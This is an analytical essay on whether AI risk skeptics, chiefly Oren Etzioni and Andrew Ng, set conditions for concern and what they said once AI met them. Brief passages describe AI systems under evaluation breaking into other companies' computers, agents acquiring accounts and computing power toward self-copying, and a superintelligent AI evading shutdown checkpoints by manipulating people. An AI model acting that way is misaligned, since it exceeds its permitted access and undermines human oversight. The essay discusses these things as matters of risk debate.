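# AI risk skeptics' stated conditions for concern, and what happened when they were met

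## What counts as a stated condition, and how to tell whether it was moved

An AI risk skeptic is someone who has publicly argued that catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is negligible, or too remote to act on now. An AI risk proponent has publicly argued that the risk is serious enough to act on now. The two sides were arguing well before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some skeptics said what would change their minds or cited something machines could not do as the reason they were not worried. AI systems have since done many of those things. Proponents often accuse skeptics of then moving the goalposts, which means replacing a stated condition with a harder or different one after AI meets it, without conceding that AI met it.

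The dispute is mostly about human extinction, though writers on both sides switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without defining them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to it. In the first, people cause the disaster with AI's help, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using it to design a pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and resists correction, because staying switched on and gathering resources would help it reach almost any goal. The second route usually assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks, or something more capable still.

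Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted skeptics' objections into six groups. One concerns priorities (superintelligence is too far off, other problems are more urgent) and another is technical (nobody can build it, or people can always turn it off). Two more concern safety research and ethics. Yampolskiy labels a fifth group biased, including the plea to keep quiet in case talk of danger costs AI research its funding, and the sixth is miscellaneous. Yampolskiy argues for concern about AI risk, likens skepticism to climate change denial, and prescribes education as the cure, so the list is more useful for identifying objections than for judging their strength. In a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) separated denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who grant some danger but doubt its extent.

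Swoboda and colleagues point out that most of this skepticism appears in interviews, opinion pieces and posts, and seldom in academic papers, which makes it harder to state precisely. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the proponents' academic literature, reading 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and found many bold claims with little support. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) writes as a skeptic himself. He is an artist who looks for AI's glitches, and he finds the machines fragile and fears that talk of imminent AGI leads people to trust brittle systems too much.

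Bareis and colleagues also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge them more or less plausible. If they are right, evidence cannot directly settle the argument about extinction, but it can settle smaller claims about what AI systems do. When a skeptic ties an opinion on risk to one of those claims, anyone can check whether the claim is true.

### Why the date of a statement matters

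In *The Preregistration Revolution*, the psychologists Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) distinguish prediction, which the data can still prove wrong, from postdiction, which is explaining a result once it is known. Hindsight bias blurs the two, because people tend to feel after an event that they saw it coming. Vague predictions blur them further. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, finds that one improved, and decides that this was the outcome that mattered.

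Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* gives the reason for it that is most relevant to skeptics: a written record shows whether an explanation survived a test or needed patching afterwards. A skeptic who says in 2026 that exam scores never mattered may be sincere, and may even be right, but nobody can verify it without an earlier record, such as a statement the skeptic published in 2016.

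Writing a prediction down may do little to reduce the writer's own hindsight bias. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their results seemed in retrospect. Preregistration made no difference (the correlation was −0.01). Readers still benefit from a written prediction, because they can compare it with the outcome whatever the author remembers.

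### Three forms of statement

An explicit trigger has the form "if X happens, worry". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention the advice to "wait for the canaries to collapse", which refers to the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. This advice becomes a trigger that others can check once someone specifies which events count as canaries. In their survey, they reply that waiting amounts to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Their objection is about whether the warning comes early enough to be useful, which is a separate question from whether the condition has been met.

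An implied trigger has the form "X has not happened, so do not worry". Yampolskiy's list contains a template for this argument, in which robots "can't even do some basic thing" and so cannot endanger humanity. Someone who says this hasn't promised to worry once robots can do the basic thing, but the reason they gave for not worrying will no longer hold.

Other statements predict only that AI will not do X, without mentioning risk. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She was describing what a machine could do, though Yampolskiy lists her sentence among the objections to AI risk. A machine that originated something would prove her wrong without suggesting that she should have been frightened.

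Capability skepticism is the view that AI systems cannot do some task, or will not for a long time. Risk skepticism is the view that even very capable AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Many people hold one view without the other, so a failed prediction about capability counts against someone's view of risk only if they connected the two. This report therefore counts only two kinds of published claim as stated conditions: explicit triggers, which are claims that some AI achievement would justify concern, and implied triggers, which are claims that the absence of such an achievement justifies a lack of concern.

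### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A sufficient condition is enough by itself to produce a result, while a necessary condition is required but may not be enough. Clouds are necessary for rain, for example, but many cloudy days are dry.

An explicit trigger makes X sufficient for concern, because the speaker has said that worry is warranted if X happens. An implied trigger, such as "No X, so no danger", is weaker. It makes X necessary for danger but leaves open what follows once X happens, since the speaker may have had other reasons for not worrying. In a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, Skeptics Society founder Michael Shermer said that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that a failure at any step prevents the disaster. Someone who thinks this way can see the first condition met and remain unconcerned because a later one may fail.

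The checkpoints argument, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, has the same structure. According to this argument, before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Each step is a chance to stop. Swoboda and colleagues reply that these chances are not equally good. A system far cleverer than its makers could probably get around the later barriers by manipulating people or earning its own money. If so, the first checkpoint provides most of the protection, and once it has been passed, a skeptic has less reason for confidence than the number of remaining steps would suggest.

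Even so, meeting a necessary condition should change something. Let C be the catastrophe and X an achievement without which C cannot happen. Then the probability of C, given that X has happened, is

P(C | X) = P(C) / P(X).

Suppose a skeptic says catastrophe would require X, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of X at 1 in 20. If X happens, the skeptic has to raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 50. That is twenty times higher, but a reasonable person might still not be alarmed. If the skeptic had thought X nearly certain all along, the estimate would barely change. So the less likely a skeptic said X was, the more they should revise their estimate when it happens. Others can fairly ask the skeptic to make that revision openly, but a necessary condition being met does not by itself require alarm.

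### Four questions and five outcomes

Checking a case means asking what condition the skeptic stated and when, whether it was specific enough to test, whether AI met it, and what the skeptic did next.

Many statements aren't specific enough to count as conditions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces part of the problem to the word "intelligence", which has never had a standard definition. Researchers who examined OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 thought it could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete AGI. Two years later, Salvaggio called the evidence of any trajectory towards AGI flimsy. If someone promised to worry "when we get AGI", that condition could therefore have been met already or be decades away, depending on whom they asked. A condition that names a test and a pass mark is far easier to check.

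For the last question, take an invented skeptic who wrote in 2015 that nobody need worry about AI until it could pass a school physics exam. An AI system passes one in 2023. She can respond in five ways:

- She follows through, and says that she is now worried.
- She falls back on a reason she gave earlier. Her 2015 essay also said that machines have no desires, and she now rests her case on that.
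- She gives a new reason: exams were a poor guide, and she will worry when a machine can run a laboratory.
- She disputes that AI met the condition, perhaps because the exam paper was in the system's training data.
- She says nothing.

Of these responses, only giving a new reason can amount to moving the goalposts, and it doesn't if she first admits that the machine passed her exam. Falling back on the older reason is consistent, though a reader may wonder why she put the exam first. If she disputes the result, the strength of her objection depends on her evidence. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because people have no duty to revisit every old interview and many never hear that their condition was met.

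It is easy to grade opponents more strictly than friends, so if a near miss excuses a skeptic, it must also excuse a proponent. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years scoring political experts on their forecasts. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts who had missed commonly said they had nearly been right, but almost none of them made the same excuse for someone else.

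### The AI effect and the opposite complaint

The suspicion that people redefine intelligence to exclude machines is at least half a century old. Its best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said in about 1970 that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Tesler notes in his *CV* that people usually misquote him as saying "artificial intelligence". The misquotation loses his point about human pride. Many people define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, so to them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Others named this the AI effect. Chess, the standard example, was a mark of intellect until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics then attributed the win to brute-force calculation.

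*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons 2023) describes experiments in which two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested a version of this idea. They listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shares (such as using logic and language) and ten that it seemingly lacks (such as having a personality and being moral). About 800 people read an article, half of them about AI's advances and half about trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI seemingly lacks. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to logic and language, but they did not, so the results support only half of Tesler's complaint. The participants were also rating what makes someone human, which is quite different from judging whether a machine is dangerous.

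Changing a test can also improve it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes the complaint that people move the goalposts, citing translation and fluent conversation as abilities that once counted as sure signs of intelligence. It then offers another reading, that people revise their tests because they have learned more about what intelligence is. For example, perhaps nobody knew that a machine could play grandmaster chess and do nothing else until somebody built one.

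The opposite complaint is that machines pass tests without having the ability the tests are meant to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items used to compare AI systems. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Among those that defined the ability being tested, nearly half used a contested definition. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it gives little idea of how a system would cope with harder numbers.

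Contamination is a cruder problem, in which test items or their answers turn up in a system's training data and inflate its score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a clear case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some of them. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, which unfairly lowered models' scores on those items while contamination inflated them on others.

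OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. By then, leading models had gone from solving 23.3% of its public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Here too, some tests were too strict and others were so loose that incomplete fixes passed. A skeptic who disputes a result therefore has to find a flaw that raised the score, and the objection carries more weight if the skeptic made it before the machine passed.

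### The models, 2019 to 2026

Whether a condition sounded demanding depends on what AI could do when its author wrote it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text) that could write a plausible paragraph or two before becoming incoherent. GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. ChatGPT introduced such models to the general public in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its successor, o3, followed within months. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash came out at the end of 2025. By late 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini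 4, and models often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

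## Oren Etzioni's list of warning signs

In February 2020, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* in *MIT Technology Review*. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, and had been arguing against fears of AI since at least 2014. He named four developments that would show human-level AI was approaching, and wrote that nobody needed to worry about AI turning evil until they started to happen.

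### What Etzioni committed himself to

Etzioni thought people could speculate about superintelligence endlessly, so he asked what signs, which he called canaries, would show that it was "around the corner". Winning at games didn't qualify, because engineers did most of the work of framing each game for the machine. He credited AlphaGo's victories at Go to the people at DeepMind who built it. He also ruled out the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because he thought human-level AI would already have arrived by the time a machine passed it.

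His first canary was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager learning to drive does this when she signs up for lessons, notices that her parallel parking is poor, practices it, and uses the instructor's feedback. In machine learning, people choose the problem, collect and label the data, and decide what counts as success, and then the machine finds statistical patterns. At a conference covered by MIT Technology Review, Etzioni said that people do 99 percent of the work.

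The second canary was a self-driving car that could drive as well as a person, even in unusual situations such as someone crossing the street in a wheelchair. The third was an AI doctor. AI could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but a doctor also interviews patients, considers complications and consults colleagues.

Etzioni's fourth warning sign was AI passing limited versions of the Turing test. He told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer. He had adapted the sentence from the Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. When AI can't understand what "it" refers to, he wrote, "it's hard to believe it is poised to take over the world". The warning sign would be met if Alexa could hold a substantive conversation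 on a rich topic.

If a canary did collapse, Etzioni wrote, "we will have ample time before the emergence of human-level AI" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. He would then have to say that human-level AI was closer than he had thought and that work on off-switches should begin, but he would not have to expect a catastrophe. He would also have to drop Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which he endorsed only "until the canaries start dying".

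In October 2020, after GPT-3's release, Etzioni discussed the model with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Etzioni called his warning signs "trip wires" and said they hadn't been tripped yet. Until they were, he said, the danger was hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries" away, though he didn't want anyone to be complacent.

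Etzioni also told Stanford HAI that he would start a serious Turing test by giving the machine the full SAT, the American college-entrance exam, including the essay questions. Only a machine that scored reasonably well would go on to chat with him about films and the weather, where it could fool him with social tricks. He didn't think anyone would want to rely on GPT-3 for the SAT. The exam was the first stage of a test of intelligence, so a pass would not by itself have been a reason for alarm.

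### Objections to the promise of ample time

A critic on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, answered the essay line by line in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. The critic accepted much of the list. They agreed that no machine could yet formulate its own learning problems, doubted that one would within ten years, and thought human-level AI would probably be very close once one did. Their main complaint was that such a late warning would be little use to anyone whose preparations take years.

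Let L be the time between the first canary's death and human-level AI, and P the time people need to make such AI safe. Waiting for a canary is safe only if

L > P.

Etzioni did not estimate the time between the canaries and superintelligence (L) or the time needed to prepare (P). He introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was near, which suggests that L is short, but then promised ample time, which suggests that it is long. The only preparations he mentioned were off-switches and red lines. The critic called this naive and thought the work might take many years. Even someone who expects L to be ten years and P to be eight shouldn't wait for the canaries, because if L were three years shorter or P three years longer, the work would be unfinished when superintelligence arrived.

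The critic compared Etzioni to someone who refuses to fund the Centers for Disease Control until a local epidemic is spreading. A commenter added that some research is useful only if it comes early. For example, knowing which kinds of AI would be easiest to make safe helps only while researchers can still choose between them. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, saw less disagreement between the two sides. Englander read Etzioni's argument as requiring him to worry sooner if the time after a warning sign turned out to be short.

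Etzioni thought people who wanted to prepare anyway were repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to live as a Christian. The same logic would support obeying a God who sends people to hell for every Christian act, so it can justify almost anything. The critic replied that people wear seatbelts even though a car crash today is less likely than human-level AI arriving soon.

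I think the critic's reply works even without that comparison. Pascal's wager goes wrong because an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however small, but experts did not think the probability of superintelligence was tiny. In Etzioni's own 2016 survey, most of them chose "more than 25 years", which he took to mean "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that his headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

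The critic also thought Etzioni's list was as speculative as the books Etzioni criticized, since he chose the canaries by intuition. A year later, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose them. Experts name the milestones they think lie on the way to some outcome, then together draw a graph with an arrow from each milestone to those it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because a breakthrough there should set off others. The paper tries the method on two outcomes, high-level machine intelligence and AI that undermines democracy.

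By that standard, some of Etzioni's canaries are better than others. A machine that sets its own learning problems could speed up most other AI research. An AI doctor would mainly be a product of earlier advances, so the warning would probably come late.

### The canaries by late 2026

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's warning signs to appear. He had asked only for a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, and ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject at length when it came out in November 2022. Language models have since matched people on Winograd schemas.

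AI has also met the SAT condition, at least on the score. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 out of 800 in mathematics, better than roughly nine in ten human test-takers. OpenAI also scored each exam without the questions it had found in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores. Whether AI has met the essay part of the condition is less clear, because the College Board dropped the essay for most students in 2021. On the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, which is about average.

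The clearest early evidence of machines formulating their own learning problems comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In 2025 its AI Scientist-v2 took a broad topic, proposed hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the machine-learning experiments and wrote up the results. Sakana submitted three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reviewers scored one above the bar for acceptance, which is lower for workshops than for the main conference. Sakana then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

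In the Stanford interview, Etzioni described this canary as a program that decides what it wants to learn, labels the data and sets the loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors). AI systems can now do all of this within a topic that a person gives them. Nothing in Sakana's system resembles the teenager's wish to drive, so someone who thinks personal motivation was part of the condition could call it partly met. I would call it met, because Etzioni's name for it was "the automatic formulation of learning problems", and the critic who said it would take more than ten years was also wrong.

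Self-driving cars have partly met the condition Etzioni set for them. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. Crashes that caused serious injury were 85 percent rarer than among human drivers in the same areas, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent rarer. But Waymo was assessing its own cars, and they drove only in parts of four American cities, whereas a competent human driver can also manage an unfamiliar road in another country. Still, progress beat one of Etzioni's forecasts, in Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, that AI would be driving people "at least sometimes" by 2035.

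One of Etzioni's warning signs, AI doctors, has partly appeared. Google tested a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE in a randomized study that *Nature* published in 2025. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The format favored AMIE, though, because doctors seldom work by text chat.

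In a randomized trial of 50 physicians, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning about written cases, while those with only the usual reference works scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. These results cover interviewing and diagnosis, which are a large part of what Etzioni asked for, but not examining a patient or handling the unexpected over weeks of treatment. The number of AI doctors in practice would be a poor measure of capability because, as Englander noted in 2020, safety worries could keep a capable system out of use.

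### What he said next

Etzioni had written "a canary", so one warning sign was enough to start the period of ample time, which began no later than 2023. In August of that year he spoke at a policy forum in Aspen, which Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023) records in full. The interviewer suggested that generative AI hadn't changed his views at all. Etzioni answered that it was remarkably powerful and "creates a new set of threats", and that he disagreed with earlier speakers who had played down how different it was. But he still called it a tool "with very, very limited autonomy, if any".

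He compared AI to a self-driving car, which doesn't tell its passengers where to go. He said "eventually we'll have self-driving cars", although driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. He also warned the audience against assuming that exponential progress would continue. He didn't mention the canaries, and nobody asked him about them.

By early 2026 Etzioni had co-founded Vercept, a company whose AI agents operate a computer by reading the screen and pressing buttons. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026), he complained that an agent could save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had described AI as a new digital species. Etzioni disagreed, saying AI agents were power tools people use to do their own work.

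That summer OpenAI and other developers disclosed that AI systems under evaluation had broken into other companies' computers. Etzioni wrote in GeekWire in August that nobody should have been surprised. He had argued since 2018 that an AI system will pursue the goal it is given whether or not people like the implications, and he now added, "the more capable AI gets, the more can go wrong". He also wrote that agents that open accounts and buy computing power are a short step from copying themselves.

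Etzioni put little faith in alignment, the effort to give AI systems values that people would approve of. A system that behaves well 99.9 percent of the time would still commit a thousand violations in every million tasks. He preferred what he called bounded autonomy, in which separate software limits what an agent can touch, much as a circuit breaker protects a house regardless of what caused the surge. He reminded readers that he had called for an "impregnable" off-switch in 2017. He told people who feared that AI would get past any barrier through persuasion or speed that "AI is not God" and that they were assuming it was omnipotent.

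Etzioni's 2026 column comes close to following through. He had said in 2020 that a canary's death would be the time to design off-switches and draw red lines, and the column urges companies to do much the same. But it doesn't mention the canaries, so it doesn't show whether he thought any had died or how much of the ample time was left. The promise remains untested, because people still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived.

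In October, Etzioni (2026) wrote in *Etzioni on AI* about a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who warns about AI risk. They disagreed about whether human error or a rogue AI system was to blame for the OpenAI incident. Both expected self-regulation by companies to fail and wanted AI systems to have only the access their tasks require. Tegmark had already told Democracy Now! that the incident was a "canary in the coal mine".

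### Was autonomy always the reason?

A defender of Etzioni could say that the canaries never mattered much, because his real argument was that AI has no will of its own. He did make that argument early. University of Washington CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* quotes his December 2014 essay, which says the dystopian view of AI is wrong "for one simple reason": it equates intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that expecting AI to act for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Etzioni (2017) made the same distinction in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* When he called AI a tool in 2023, he was falling back on a reason he had first given nine years before.

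In the 2020 essay, however, Etzioni barely uses that reason. He argues mainly that human-level AI is a long way off, as he did in his 2016 article about the expert survey. At least one reader took the 2014 essay that way too. A LessWrong post, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, summarized it as claiming that AGI won't happen, "at least not any time soon". The remoteness of human-level AI was therefore a separate reason for not worrying, and the warning signs that have since appeared weaken it whatever one thinks about autonomy.

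The argument from autonomy has also become less reassuring. In 2014 Etzioni denied that AI would act for its own purposes. In 2026 he described a danger from AI that pursues purposes people gave it and acquires money, accounts and computing power along the way. These views are consistent, but AI risk proponents had long warned that a system could do great harm in pursuit of almost any goal, including one its makers chose, and a lack of its own purposes does not protect against that.

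The 2014 essay also made a testable claim. As evidence that AI was at a very early stage, Etzioni wrote that programs could not "pass science tests for fourth-graders", and he expected much of what children find easy to stay hard for AI for many years. In Technica Curiosa's *The AI Paradox* (2019), he explained the difficulty with a typical question: if you move a plant from a dark room towards a window, will its leaves grow faster? A machine could easily store the facts about photosynthesis but had difficulty identifying them as relevant.

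Etzioni's institute was building a system called Aristo to answer such questions. In 2016 the institute ran a public contest on eighth-grade science, and the best of several hundred teams scored 59 percent. In September 2019 the institute announced that Aristo had scored over 90 percent on New York State's eighth-grade science exam and over 80 percent on the twelfth-grade one, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

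The institute announced Aristo's success five months before Etzioni published his list of warning signs, so the result was hardly concealed, and the fourth-grade tests had been only a supporting detail in 2014. Yet the 2020 essay doesn't mention Aristo, and seven months after it appeared, Etzioni was asking machines to pass a harder school exam, the SAT.

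## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Etzioni borrowed his line about overpopulation on Mars from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught AI at Stanford, helped start Google's deep-learning team, Google Brain, and co-founded the online course company Coursera. Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when he first made the comparison. He repeated it for years in versions that made different claims, but unlike Etzioni, he never attached a list of warning signs to it.

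### The versions, 2015 to 2017

Ng made the remark in a February 2015 interview, which is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonize the planet in hundreds of years, and pollution might then kill some of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, he said, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant.

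The interviewer asked whether Ng expected sentient AI within 40 years. Ng gave no date, but he said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited machine translation, where the best systems had been trained on nearly every English text that had a Chinese counterpart, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text.

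Early in 2016 Ng answered a question on Quora about whether AI threatened humanity, and HuffPost republished his answer as *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. He added a line to his Mars comparison: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He saw no "realistic path" to AI threatening humanity. He said deep learning was limited because almost all its value came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labeled, and labeled examples are scarce. He hoped for a breakthrough in unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, but said nobody could predict when it would come. He also complained that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

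*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that, at a conference that March, Ng granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't mind if other people set up committees to study the question, as long as he didn't have to join one. At Stanford in 2017, he said there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years (Lynch, 2017). *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

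Ng described the danger differently over time, as AI turning evil in 2015, as evil superintelligence and killer robots in 2016, and as sentience in 2017. Sentience is the least relevant of these, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. The absence of sentient machines would therefore be little evidence about whether the danger was real.

### What would count as landing

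The remark claims that the danger is far off, that nobody can see a path to it, and that people can do nothing useful about it yet. Ng never said what development in AI would correspond to landing on Mars, and the answer would be different for each claim.

In the claim about distance, landing on Mars might stand for building a machine that handles a wide range of mental work, and the later settlement for reaching human-level AI. On that reading, the landing happened in about 2023. But someone could just as well count human-level AI as the landing and say it hasn't happened yet. The analogy gives no way to choose between these readings. It makes clear that Ng finds the worry absurd, but gives almost no indication of what would make it less absurd.

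Ng's forecast of "hundreds of years" is also hard to check, because a disaster could refute it at any time but nobody can confirm it before the 2200s. His reasons are easier to test. The shortage of labeled data stopped being a barrier within about three years of the Quora answer, when GPT-2 and its successors provided the kind of breakthrough he had hoped for by learning mainly from predicting the next word of ordinary, unlabeled text. His point about translation has held up better. Language models are still trained on far more text than any person could read, so he was right that machines and people learn differently, though not if he thought the difference would keep machines from doing skilled work.

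The claim that nobody can see a path is hard to test as Ng usually put it, because "I don't see any path" describes what Ng sees and stays true until he changes his mind. Others in his field thought they saw one. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. But a survey answer doesn't describe a path. To meet Ng's condition, someone would have to lay out a sequence of steps from existing systems to disaster that a skeptic agrees is plausible.

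The possibility of useful work is the easiest of the three conditions to check. A technique that makes AI behave better and that came from research into AI going wrong would meet it, and one appeared quickly. In June 2017, three months after Lynch's report of the Stanford talk, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of both companies' safety teams, showed that they could train an AI system on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. Developers later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make chatbots helpful and less likely to give dangerous answers.

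In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a December 2023 letter in his newsletter *The Batch*, Ng himself credited this method and related ones with making chatbots "quite safe", and advertised a course on it. The letter treats the good behavior of current models as a reason to think extinction unlikely. He therefore can't also treat the research behind that behavior as irrelevant to extinction, even though a defender could reasonably object that stopping a chatbot from being rude or reckless is a present-day problem, and that nobody knows whether the same training would restrain a system smarter than its trainers.

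### Russell's reply, and Ng's best defense

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had disputed Etzioni's reading of the 2016 expert survey, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, makes two points. One is that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows in advance how long a solution will take. The same comparison between time left and time needed weakened Etzioni's promise of ample time.

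Russell also argued that the analogy is false. Listeners find it persuasive because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI as capable as possible. He wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to settle everyone on Mars without first working out where the air, water and food would come from.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that superintelligence is a remote accident, but a weaker one to Ng's complaint that he didn't know what to work on. Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid is going, and everyone knows that settlers need oxygen, but in 2015 it was much less obvious what problem AI researchers needed to solve. Russell did propose one. He thought the basic fault was that engineers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, which people can never specify completely, and that researchers should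 replace that design. Even if his solution is open to doubt, researchers could start work on the problem.

Ng's best defense is that he was talking about how to spend effort and made no forecast. His remark about committees supports this, as does the 2015 interview, where he talked about what he did and didn't "work on". LessWrong users argued about the interview that March in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), and one of them defended him along these lines. The commenter thought Ng's statement that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively was accurate even for someone who had looked into it. Another replied that Ng had compared it to a problem that would be ridiculous to work on, and so was calling the worry ridiculous too.

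The remark is hard to fault as an explanation of Ng's own career. In the Quora answer he goes further and tells policymakers that they are wasting resources, advice that depends on his forecast. If the danger were 20 years away, "not productive right now" would be much harder to defend. Ng has also changed his view of job losses. From 2015 to 2017 he said they were the more serious problem, but in 2026 he told readers of *The Batch* that there would be no AI "jobpocalypse".

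Critics have sometimes overstated the case against Ng. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post written five months after ChatGPT came out, treats his remark as a failed prediction and suggests that it embarrassed him. ChatGPT was good evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had implied, but what he had placed centuries away was AI turning evil, and ChatGPT had not done that.

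### What Ng has said since 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Ng opposed the pause in a public conversation with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he now expected another "30 or 50 years" of progress, "and then maybe we'll have some sort of AGI". He thought the idea of an AI system escaping and outwitting everyone would remain implausible "for decades or maybe centuries or maybe even longer".

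In 2015 his range had started at hundreds of years, and now it started at decades, a change he didn't mention. His advice depended heavily on the date, since he argued that a six-month pause could hardly help on a 50-year journey. He also said that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than pausing, so by then he no longer thought the work was unproductive.

Someone in the audience asked what would have to happen for a pause to be a good idea. Ng didn't name a condition, but said that governments can order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can switch off an escaped virus.

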